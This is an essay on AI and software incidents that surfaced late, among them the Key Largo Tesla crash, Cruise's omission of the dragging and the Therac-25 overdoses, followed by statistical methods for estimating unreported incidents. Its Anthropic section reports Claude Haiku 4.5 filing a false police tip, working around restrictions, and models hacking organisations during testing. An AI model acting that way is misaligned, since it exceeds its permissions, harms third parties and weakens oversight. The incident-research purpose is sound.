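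An official investigation can end long before the legal consequences do. The NTSB does not determine anyone's rights or liabilities, and federal law forbids using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The grand jury charged Rafaela Vasquez over the Tempe crash nine months after the board adopted its final report. Readers can mistake even a preliminary report for the end of an investigation. When the NTSB (2021) released one on the Spring crash, it warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause.

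Dismissals are probably the easiest of these documents to misread. A company can truthfully announce that a court has dismissed the case against it even if it has just paid the plaintiff to drop the claim. The docket often shows which kind of dismissal it was, because a judge who dismisses a case after considering the arguments usually gives reasons, while a stipulation between the two sides may give none. Even a reasoned opinion may concern only a deadline or the court's jurisdiction, in which case the judge never considered whether the AI system caused the harm.

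Regulators' letters also need careful reading. When NHTSA closes a defect investigation without a recall, it often adds that the closure is not a finding that no defect exists. Readers should therefore look for the reason NHTSA gave for closing it, such as a software update that fixed the problem or too few reported crashes to establish a pattern.

A good post-mortem includes enough detail, such as times, software versions, the cause and the fix, for an outsider to check some of it. A statement that a company "has resolved the issue" contains none of this. It may mean that engineers corrected the fault, that the company refunded one customer or that it switched off the feature for a week.

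The wording of an AIID record can also hint at how a matter ended. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to state a regulator's or court's formal finding directly, but to keep calling wrongdoing "alleged" after a settlement without an admission. An "allegedly" in the title of an old record may therefore mean that the case settled, that it is still open, or that nobody has updated the record.

A judgment acquitting the five employees would close the criminal case against them over the death in Chakan, but it might not explain why the robot fell. The factory inspectorate is more likely to have examined the machine, so its report would be the better place to learn whether AI was involved in the accident.

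## Incidents that resurfaced after months or years

Important new facts about an incident sometimes emerge long after people have stopped writing about it. The six incidents below resurfaced, or became public for the first time, through a trial, a regulator, a journalist, a later disaster or a company's own review. Because they are well-known cases, they show how this can happen but not how often. Three of them were unknown to the public until then, and an incident database would have had no record of them.

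### The missing crash data from Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at more than 60 miles per hour and hit a young couple who had parked at the roadside, according to Local 10 News' *Miami federal jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

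At first the crash had a simple explanation, because McGee admitted that he had looked away. He later settled with Angulo and the Benavides family. For their lawsuit against Tesla, they also needed to know what the car had detected before the crash. Tesla said it didn't have the data.

In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui traced what happened to the data. Moments after the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot", a file of what its cameras had detected, to Tesla's servers. After the servers confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. An engineer on the Autopilot team later testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the server copy as well.

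About two months after the crash, Florida Highway Patrol investigator David Riso took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told Riso the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

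By 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers were preparing to go to trial without the data. In a last attempt to find it, they got the two computers back from the Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but the hacker objected because this could have triggered a software update that destroyed the snapshot. In October 2024 the hacker opened a forensic copy of the computer's contents instead, and within minutes found the data, along with Tesla's confirmation that it had received the snapshot.

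Finding the data had taken five and a half years, and most people heard about it only because of the trial in the summer of 2025. Jurors watched a video the hacker had made from the data. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and had planned a path straight through Angulo's truck. At 60 miles per hour, a car covers 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds.

Tesla's lawyer argued that the video helped the company because it showed that McGee could have reacted in time if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. The jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla. It awarded $129 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025). Tesla owed a third of the compensatory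 damages and all of the punitive damages, or about $243 million.

Tesla's lawyer told the jury about the data, "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did." The company says the snapshot was always on its servers, which is hard to reconcile with the engineer's testimony unless there was a second copy or someone restored the deleted one. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data, but ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it.

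The verdict is not yet final. Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, according to Fintool's *Tesla Loses $243 Million Autopilot Verdict Appeal* (2026), an article written by an AI agent. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and business and legal groups have filed briefs supporting the company. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending in its last update on 9 July, and no ruling seems to have followed.

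An outsider could have known part of this much earlier, though not what the car had detected. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* gives the trial case number as 1:21-cv-21940, and the "21" after the colon means that the court opened the case in 2021, four years before the verdict. (Thadani and Siddiqui date the joint lawsuit against Tesla to 2024, perhaps because the plaintiffs combined their claims then.) Anyone who checked the docket in 2021 would have seen that the crash was still in dispute. Electrek, a website about electric vehicles, also reported the fight over the data before the Washington Post did.

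Angulo and the sister of Benavides Leon said they had turned down "a lot of money" from Tesla for a confidential settlement because they wanted people to know how the company had treated them. If they had accepted, the snapshot could have stayed in the lawyers' files, perhaps under a protective order, and the public might never have learned of it. The hacker thinks this way of recovering data is becoming unavailable, because Tesla has since tightened access to it.

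### What Cruise left out in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so it pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

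In their first headlines, news outlets blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise's executives wanted to correct this, so staff showed reporters a 21-second video that ended just before the robotaxi reached the woman. Shortly after midnight, the communications team wrote in a draft statement for reporters that the robotaxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The public heard a true account of a hit-and-run driver, but not that the robotaxi had dragged the woman.

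The team did not know about the dragging when it drafted that line. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later reconstructed the night for the boards of Cruise and GM, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities commission. At 3:45 a.m., a Cruise director posted on an internal chat channel that the car had moved again after the collision. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day.

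In those briefings, Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. They had decided to let the video "speak for itself". Poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it properly in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise brought up the dragging.

NHTSA required written reports describing what happened before, during and after the crash. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise also omitted the dragging from the report it filed the day after the crash, and did not correct this in another report ten days after the crash. The company mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report, according to Smith (2024), a legal scholar. By then the state had made it public.

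On 24 October, after three weeks of silence, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of concealing the dragging, which the department said it had learned about from another government agency. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from Cruise. On 3 October, the same day as its first incomplete report, Cruise had sent NHTSA a copy of the full video, which contradicted the report.

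Three weeks is short compared with Key Largo, but the legal consequences took another year to become clear. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It had also amended its reports on four other crashes to add details, which suggests that those reports had been incomplete too. That November it admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the agreement within three years.

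In January 2024, by contrast, Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, errors of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Its lawyers had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith points out that the firm was working for GM as well as Cruise, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. The report is valuable as a timeline of who knew what, but it did not settle the question of intent, on which more emerged ten months later.

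Some people outside Cruise knew about the dragging from the start. The city's police, fire and transport agencies saw the full video on 3 October without connection problems and, according to Cruise employees, discussed the dragging with them. A reporter might have learned about it by asking one of those agencies whether the car moved after the impact. The fire department had announced that rescuers found a woman "pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle", but this would also have been true if the car had stopped on top of her without dragging her.

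### The intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its AI. Executives told employees about the breach at an all-staff meeting that April.

The executives told nobody else. Two people familiar with the matter later said the executives saw no reason to announce the breach because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the breach a threat to national security and did not inform the FBI.

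About 15 months after the staff meeting, The New York Times published the story, which also ran as The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Its sources were the two unnamed people, who also described a dispute inside the company about security. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical work on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries, including the Chinese government, from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but argued that the real reason was political. The company denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

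A very attentive outsider could have known a month earlier that something had happened, because Aschenbrenner mentioned a major security incident at OpenAI in a June 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported this at the time. Listeners could not have learned from his remark what the hacker took or that the company had not told the FBI.

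Before that, an outsider would have had nowhere to look for the incident. No customer had lost data, so nobody outside the company had a reason to complain or sue. The incident databases would not have helped much either. The event would probably have failed the AIID's but-for test, because a person broke into a messaging system and no AI system caused the harm. Even California's SB 53 would not require a company to report a repeat of this incident, because the hacker took no model weights and injured nobody.

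The executives may have been right that the hacker was acting alone. But by not telling the FBI, they left that judgment to the company, which had an interest in the answer. Outsiders could question the reasoning once the story came out, but they still had no independent investigation to compare it with.

The Times story may have appeared when it did partly because OpenAI had changed its employment agreements. About six weeks earlier, the company had told former employees that it would not enforce most of its bans on criticism. There is no evidence that this is why the two sources spoke, and they could have been current employees.

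### The ChatGPT account banned before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had been describing gun violence. Human reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Fortune (2026). The company decided not to, because its rule was to contact the police only about an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm, and it did not think the conversations met that standard.

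None of this was public. Companies do not normally announce that they have banned a user, and there are good privacy reasons for that. For eight months, probably only the user and people at OpenAI knew about the ban.

On 10 February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then five children and a teacher at a secondary school. The killer then died by suicide, DW reported. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the shooting. The public learned of the ban the following week, when The Wall Street Journal broke the story, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

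Within days, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed more in a letter to Canada's AI minister. After the killer's name became public, the company had discovered a second ChatGPT account that its system for catching banned users had missed. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for contacting the police some months earlier, and that under the revised criteria it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

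The company had changed its criteria before the letter, and perhaps before the shooting, but O'Leary does not mention anyone reviewing the accounts it had already banned. Such a review might have been too much work or might have raised privacy problems. If OpenAI did carry one out, it has not explained why this account did not come up.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to Tumbler Ridge in April. In September British Columbia sued the company in California. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reported that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to hand over the killer's chat history. OpenAI has also lost a bid to keep the logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. The magazine Mother Jones had reported that ChatGPT advised the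 killer on getting around its safeguards. The logs could settle whether it did, so more important disclosures may come long after the first.

No outsider could have known about the ban before the shooting. It was not yet an incident in the usual sense, because nobody had been hurt and the company had enforced its own rules. Presumably most people who lose an account for describing violence never shoot anyone, and the decision not to call the police looks far worse in hindsight than it could have in June 2025. Without the shooting, the conversations and the staff debate would probably still be unknown.

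### Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and at first there was no public account of it.

That month Anthropic did publish the results of a different review. Staff had reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs, which are tests of a model's abilities or behaviour, and found three cases in which Anthropic's models hacked into other organisations. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) described the review as a search for evidence that models could reach the internet from inside their test environments. The police tip was not one of the three cases.

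Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

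The public silence had lasted between two and three months. Fortune reported that the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A false lead in a murder case could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, so detectives would want to know about it quickly, even if the spam label made both outcomes unlikely here.

Anthropic's July review was not necessarily complete, though someone who read in August that it had checked 141,000 runs might have assumed that it was. The tip may have come too late for the review. It may also have come from a run in which the model was allowed to use the internet, in which case a search for unauthorised access would have missed it, however many runs were checked.

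An outsider would have had almost no chance of finding this incident. The police had the tip but presumably no sign that an AI model had written it. Only Anthropic could connect the tip to the model, because it had the model's records, but it had not yet noticed what was in them. The company deserves some credit for publishing an embarrassing finding, though outsiders still depend on its own account of what the review covered.

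### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It used ordinary software, not AI. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, and some of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), largely from lawsuits, depositions and government records.

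The first known overdose was in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985. A 61-year-old woman having treatment after breast cancer surgery felt intense heat and told the technician that the machine had burned her. The technician said that was impossible. She probably received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread its beam, and AECL's engineers said it could not. The machine's printout was switched off, so there was no paper record of the dose.

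The woman sued AECL and the hospital that October, and they eventually settled out of court. A second overdose had already injured a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, in July. AECL blamed a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. It told other hospitals of a problem and asked them to check a part's position by eye, but did not tell them that the machine had injured a patient.

In December 1985 a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn after treatment. Hospital staff wrote to AECL, which replied in February 1986 that the machine could not have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere. By then AECL had investigated the Hamilton accident, and the patient in Georgia had sued the company four months earlier.

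The next overdose happened a month later, on 21 March, in Tyler, Texas. AECL's engineers told the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, that they knew of no other overdoses and suggested that the patient might have had an electric shock. The hospital found no electrical fault and put the machine back into use. On 11 April it overdosed a second patient. That patient died three weeks later, and the first died that summer.

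The silence ended when Hager and the machine's operator worked out how to reproduce the fault. If the operator typed the wrong treatment mode and corrected it within about eight seconds, the software could miss the change and leave the machine with a dangerous combination of settings. AECL reported the accident to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within days, and in May, about eleven months after the injury in Georgia, the FDA declared the machine defective. The repairs did not come in time to prevent another overdose in Yakima in January 1987, which was caused by a different software error.

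There was a lawsuit in Georgia five months before the first accident at the hospital in Tyler, Texas, but in 1986 a physicist in Texas had no practical way to search another state's court files. Manufacturers had to report serious injuries to the FDA, but hospitals did not have to report them to anyone until Congress changed the law in 1990. Each hospital therefore knew about its own patient and depended on AECL to tell it about the others.

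Goldberg's reasoning from silence seemed safe to users of the Therac-25. They might well have thought that if the machine were burning patients, its manufacturer, AECL, would have told them. AECL would have been the first to hear of most accidents, but it did not pass on what it heard.

### What ended each silence

| Incident | What was public at first | How long the main fact stayed hidden | What ended the silence | Could an outsider have known earlier? |
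|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla crash in Key Largo | The crash and the driver's admission | About six years | A lawsuit that went to trial | Yes, about the lawsuit, but not what the car had detected |
| Cruise accident | The collision, without the dragging | Three weeks | A regulator | Possibly, by asking city agencies |
| Intrusion at OpenAI | Nothing | About 15 months from the staff meeting | A journalist with two inside sources | Only a hint, a month before |
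| ChatGPT account in Tumbler Ridge | Nothing | Eight months | A later disaster, then a journalist | No |
| Claude's police tip | Nothing | Two to three months | An internal review | No |
| Therac-25 overdoses | A lawsuit over one injury | About eleven months | Further accidents and a hospital physicist | In principle, from the lawsuit |

The fourth column simplifies several of these histories. The Key Largo trial would have gone ahead without the snapshot if the Highway Patrol had thrown away two old computers or the hacker had agreed to switch one on. In San Francisco, the Department of Motor Vehicles acted only after another agency told it about the dragging. A journalist revealed the Tumbler Ridge ban, but the shooting made that eight-month-old decision about one account newsworthy.

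These cases suggest that "someone would have talked" is a weak argument against a hidden incident, at least over a period of months, though people often make it. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging for three weeks. OpenAI told its staff about the intrusion, but no newspaper reported it for over a year. Most employees have good reasons not to talk, including loyalty, a contract and the belief that someone else is handling it. Whether an incident becomes public depends less on the number of insiders than on whether one of them has both a reason to speak and somebody to tell.

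A company's statement that something does not exist also deserves suspicion. Tesla said it had no data, and AECL said there had been no similar injuries. Both statements were wrong, though neither error proves that the company lied. The judge in Tesla's case did not find enough evidence of a lie, and different people at AECL may have known about different accidents. But, like a report of zero incidents, such a statement is only as reliable as the search behind it, and the hospitals in Yakima and Tyler could not tell whether AECL had searched at all. AECL's reply would have been more useful if it had listed the complaints and lawsuits the company had received and what it had done about each.

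In each of the five recent cases, the truth came out because a record or a memory had survived. The evidence was data from the car in the Tesla and Cruise cases, and the record of what the model had done in the Anthropic case. The Georgia patient's treatment had left no printout, which made it much easier for AECL to insist the machine was not at fault. Anyone investigating an old incident should find out early who has the device, the video or the logs, and how long they will keep them. A lawyer's request to preserve this evidence may be more useful than another news search.

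The incidents also differ in the public traces they left. A docket search would have revealed the Key Largo lawsuit, and today it might reveal a lawsuit like the Georgia patient's. Asking the San Francisco police might have revealed the dragging. But no search would have found the banned account or the false tip before the companies involved had a reason to recheck their own files.

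## Estimating what never resurfaced

The missing data from the Key Largo crash turned up because a copy had survived on an old computer, and Anthropic could trace the false police tip because it still had its model's records. If this evidence had not survived, nobody would have known there was anything to study, so someone who studied only incidents like these might conclude that evidence usually survives. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remained visible. Statisticians can sometimes estimate what is missing, but only with information from outside the visible cases.

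### Wald's missing planes

During the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald studied aircraft damage at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group. Analysts could count bullet holes only in planes that came back. In the popular story, officers wanted to armour the parts with the most holes, but Wald told them to armour the engines because planes with damaged engines were not returning.

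Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for that exchange. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice about armour. The best support comes from his colleague W. Allen Wallis, who recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits and that Wald worked out how to estimate which parts were really vulnerable. Even the well-known picture of a plane covered in red dots is recent. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced it to Cameron Moll, who made it around 2005 and used it in talks on web design.

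The mathematics is real, though, and the Center for Naval Analyses published Wald's memoranda thirty years after his death as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). In one hypothetical example, 400 planes go on a mission and 359 return, with 202 hits between them. Wald used the number of planes that returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on to calculate that a plane had an 85% chance of surviving any single hit.

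The engines make up 27% of the plane's surface, so about 27% of all bullets should have struck them, but they account for only 19% of the hits on the returning planes. The missing engine hits must be on planes that crashed. To get the chance of surviving a hit on a given part, Wald multiplied 85% by that part's share of the hits on returning planes and divided by its share of the surface. For the engines, this is 0.85 × 0.193 ÷ 0.269, or about 61%.

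| Part | Share of surface | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Everything else | 23% | 27% | 2% |

The fuselage has the most holes but is one of the safest places to take a hit.

The calculation works only because Wald assumed he knew where bullets would land on all the planes, including the lost ones. He explained that this can't be learned from the returning planes alone. If all their holes are in one area, either the enemy never hit the other areas or every plane hit in those areas crashed. He suggested estimating where bullets land from how widely the enemy's guns scatter their fire, or from an experiment with dummy bullets.

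Accident reports can mislead in the same way. One of Mengesha and colleagues' case studies uses a yearly report on data breaches from Verizon, a telecommunications company. In the 2025 edition, about 87% of security incidents at financial companies with at least 1,000 employees were confirmed breaches, compared with 28% at financial companies of all sizes. In the 2026 edition, the figures were about 96% and 34%. This is probably not because large companies rarely stop an attack, but because they deal with failed attacks themselves and call in the outside investigators who supply Verizon's data mainly when someone has stolen something.

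### Measured under-reporting

Surveys can reach people who never reported what happened to them. Surveys of American consumers from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about one in 20 victims of mass-market fraud (4.8%) complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles complaints about companies.

Mengesha and colleagues applied this ratio to cryptocurrency investment scams, which the FBI associates with AI-generated images and voices. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints about these scams in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025, which would mean roughly 850,000 and 1.24 million victims. Those totals may well be too high, because the 2024 complaints involved an average loss of about $138,000 ($5.8 billion in total), and someone who has lost that much is probably more likely to complain than someone who bought a fake diet pill. The surveys also predate most deepfake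 scams.

A second measurement comes from self-driving cars. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days, whether or not the press covers it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AIID from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID had no self-driving incidents in more than half of the months and never more than four in a month. The companies reported at least one collision every month, and as many as 22.

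Many of those collisions were presumably too minor to make the news, so the gap does not mean that the AIID missed hundreds of serious injuries. But the counts in the two sources could also move in opposite directions. After Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, self-driving incidents became slightly more frequent over the next six months, as the press paid more attention. The rise was too small to be statistically significant, but a reader of the AIID would have had no sign that Cruise's reported collisions had fallen.

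### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path from a harm to an incident database as a funnel with six filters. The pass rates below are invented, and each applies only to the harms that passed the filters above it.

| Filter | What has to happen | Pass rate | Left from 10,000 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | 60% | 6,000 |
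| Attribution | Someone recognises it as a failure of AI | 50% | 3,000 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 70% | 2,100 |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches a person who reports it | 20% | 420 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 40% | 168 |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | 80% | 134 |

None of these rates looks disastrous, and four of the six are at least 50%. Together they let through about 1.3% of the harms.

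The rates vary widely with the kind of harm. A fatal robotaxi crash in an American city might pass detection, recording and scope every time, attribution and reporting 95% of the time each, and capture 90% of the time. About 81% of such crashes would then enter the database. If there were 10 of these crashes and 10,000 less visible harms, the database would contain about 8 of the crashes and 134 of the other harms. The less visible harms would appear only about 17 times as common as the crashes, when they were actually 1,000 times as common.

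For the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem. Allmendinger and colleagues also warn that the databases overrepresent incidents from big, English-speaking companies.

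Chatbot conversations show how few problems can reach an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in about 4 million conversations with US users in 2025, a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AIID had 12 matching incidents for that year, six of which concerned individual people. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, but even if it were a hundred times too high, there would still have been about 40,000 such conversations. An inadequate reply is also not the same as an injury.

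After an incident enters a database, its outcome has to pass through much of the same funnel to be recorded there. Suppose that half of the 134 recorded incidents, or 67, later lead to a settlement, finding or verdict, and that 15% of these outcomes reach the database. Ten records then gain an outcome and 124 show none. Of those 124, 57 (46%) belong to incidents that did have an outcome.

### Counting what two databases both missed

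Capture-recapture estimates a hidden total from the overlap between incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose database A holds 200 incidents and database B holds 150, with 60 in common. B therefore contains 30% of the incidents in A. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, its 150 must be 30% of the total:

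estimated total = 200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500

The two databases together hold 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different incidents, so 210 are in neither. A standard adjustment for small numbers, Chapman's correction, adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives a total of about 497. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 417 to 576.

That range is valid only if an incident in A is no more likely than any other to be in B, which is almost certainly untrue of the real databases. The AIID, AIM and AIAAIC all depend on the news media, so an incident that no journalist covered has almost no chance of entering any of them.

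Very different situations could produce the same 200, 150 and 60:

| Situation | Incidents in A | Incidents in B | In both | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents have the same chance of entering each database | 200 | 150 | 60 | 500 | 500 |
| Half of the incidents get news coverage and half get none | 200 | 150 | 60 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 100 incidents are famous and 900 are obscure | 200 | 150 | 60 | 500 | 1,000 |

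In the second situation, A holds 40% of the 500 incidents that reached the news and B holds 30%, so they share 12%, or 60. The method counts these 500 correctly but leaves out the other 500. In the third, A holds 80 of the famous incidents and B holds 60, and they share 48. Of the obscure ones, A holds 120 and B holds 90, and they share 12. The famous incidents account for most of the overlap, so each database seems more complete than it is.

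Nothing in the three counts distinguishes these situations. Theodoro (2026) met the same difficulty in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, which used capture-recapture to count actions missing from AI agents' logs. The estimates could be badly wrong with no sign of it in the output, so Theodoro recommends checking how the lists were produced instead of trusting a narrow range.

Matching errors can bias the estimate in the other direction. If researchers recognise only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 500 to 750. Such misses are hard to avoid with AIM, which can split one incident across several entries. Both errors are likely with real databases, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

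Published comparisons of incident databases may also omit how much the databases overlap. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. These counts show that the databases cover the subject unevenly. But the researchers had removed duplicates, so each incident counts towards only one database, and the figures can't be used to estimate the total number of incidents, including unrecorded ones. Publishing the number of duplicates would make such studies more useful.

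The method works better with sources that get their information in different ways, such as a news database and a regulator's list of mandatory reports. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to deaths at sea. It uses the death toll of each known incident, and which reporting systems recorded it, to estimate how many incidents and deaths went unrecorded. The two need separate estimates because a boat that nobody reported may have carried fewer people than one that made the news.

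With three or more lists, researchers can check whether some pairs overlap more than chance would explain. But Theodoro points out that the total still depends on an assumption that they cannot test with the data. The estimate can also be too high as well as too low, depending on the sources. If companies settle quickly to keep lawsuits out of the news, a list of settled claims and a news database will overlap less than chance would predict, which inflates the estimate.

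Researchers could use the same arithmetic for missing outcomes. For example, one person might search news archives for the outcomes of 300 old incidents and find 40. Another might search court dockets, without seeing the first person's results, and find 30, including 20 that the first person also found. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60 outcomes. Together they found 50, so about 10 remain. The estimate excludes payments that left no trace in the press or the courts, because neither search could have found them.

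### The chance that a quiet incident will still resurface

The longer an incident stays quiet, the less likely it is to resurface. To estimate how much less likely, a researcher needs to know what share of quiet incidents ever resurface and how long they take. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% eventually resurface, half of them within three years.

Out of 1,000 quiet incidents, 200 will resurface and 800 never will. After three years, 100 have resurfaced and 900 are still quiet. Of those 900, another 100 will resurface later, so the chance for any one of them is 100 ÷ 900, or about 11%. After six years, 50 of the 850 still quiet will resurface later, or about 6%.

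The general formula is a form of Bayes' rule:

chance of still resurfacing = p × S ÷ (p × S + 1 − p)

Here p is the share of quiet incidents that ever resurface. If t years have passed, S is the share of those that take longer than that to resurface. With a median delay of m years, S = 0.5^(t ÷ m). After one year in the example, S is about 0.79, and the chance that a still-quiet incident will resurface is 0.159 ÷ 0.959, or about 17%.

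| Years of silence | If 20% ever resurface | If 50% ever resurface |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 44% |
| 3 | 11% | 33% |
| 6 | 6% | 20% |
| 10 | 2% | 9% |

The formula for S assumes that an incident that will eventually resurface has the same chance of doing so each month until it does. This is doubtful for incidents that end up in court, since a trial in the first few months is almost impossible. If only 5% of eventual resurfacings happened in the first year, a quiet year would barely lower the chance that an incident will resurface, leaving it at about 19%.

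A low result means only that more news is unlikely. The 80% of incidents that never resurface include those in which all parties honour a confidential settlement.

### Why recent cases make delays look short

Nobody seems to have measured the 20% or the three years for AI incidents. Taking the median delay among incidents that have resurfaced would underestimate the delay, because an incident from last year is counted only if it resurfaced within a year. An incident that will resurface in 2031 can't yet be distinguished from one that never will.

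The error can be large. At the same invented rates, if 1,000 incidents had gone quiet at the same point in each of the past six years, 200 from each year would eventually resurface. So far, 150 of those would have done so in the oldest group but only 41 in the newest. Altogether, 623 of the 6,000 incidents would have resurfaced, with a median delay of about 16 months. A researcher who took these figures at face value would conclude that 10% of incidents resurface instead of 20%, and would underestimate the median delay by more than half. The formula would then put the chance of resurfacing after three years of silence at about 2.5%, when the true figure is 11%.

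The researcher could avoid this by following every group for the same length of time, or by using survival analysis. Medical researchers use survival analysis for trials that end while some patients are still alive, treating those patients' deaths as "not yet" instead of "never". But no method can tell a very long delay from a permanent silence until enough time has passed. Abraham and colleagues excluded gaps of more than five years between an incident and a report, which is a reasonable way to remove errors in dates, but a study of resurfacing with the same rule would leave out the Key Largo data.

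### Correcting counts for reporting delay

A database also undercounts its newest months, because some of their incidents have not been reported yet. The count therefore seems to drop at the end, even if incidents are as frequent as before. Epidemiologists correct for this with "nowcasting". If only a fifth of a month's cases are usually on record by the end of that month, they multiply the latest month's count by five, so 4 recorded cases become an estimated 20.

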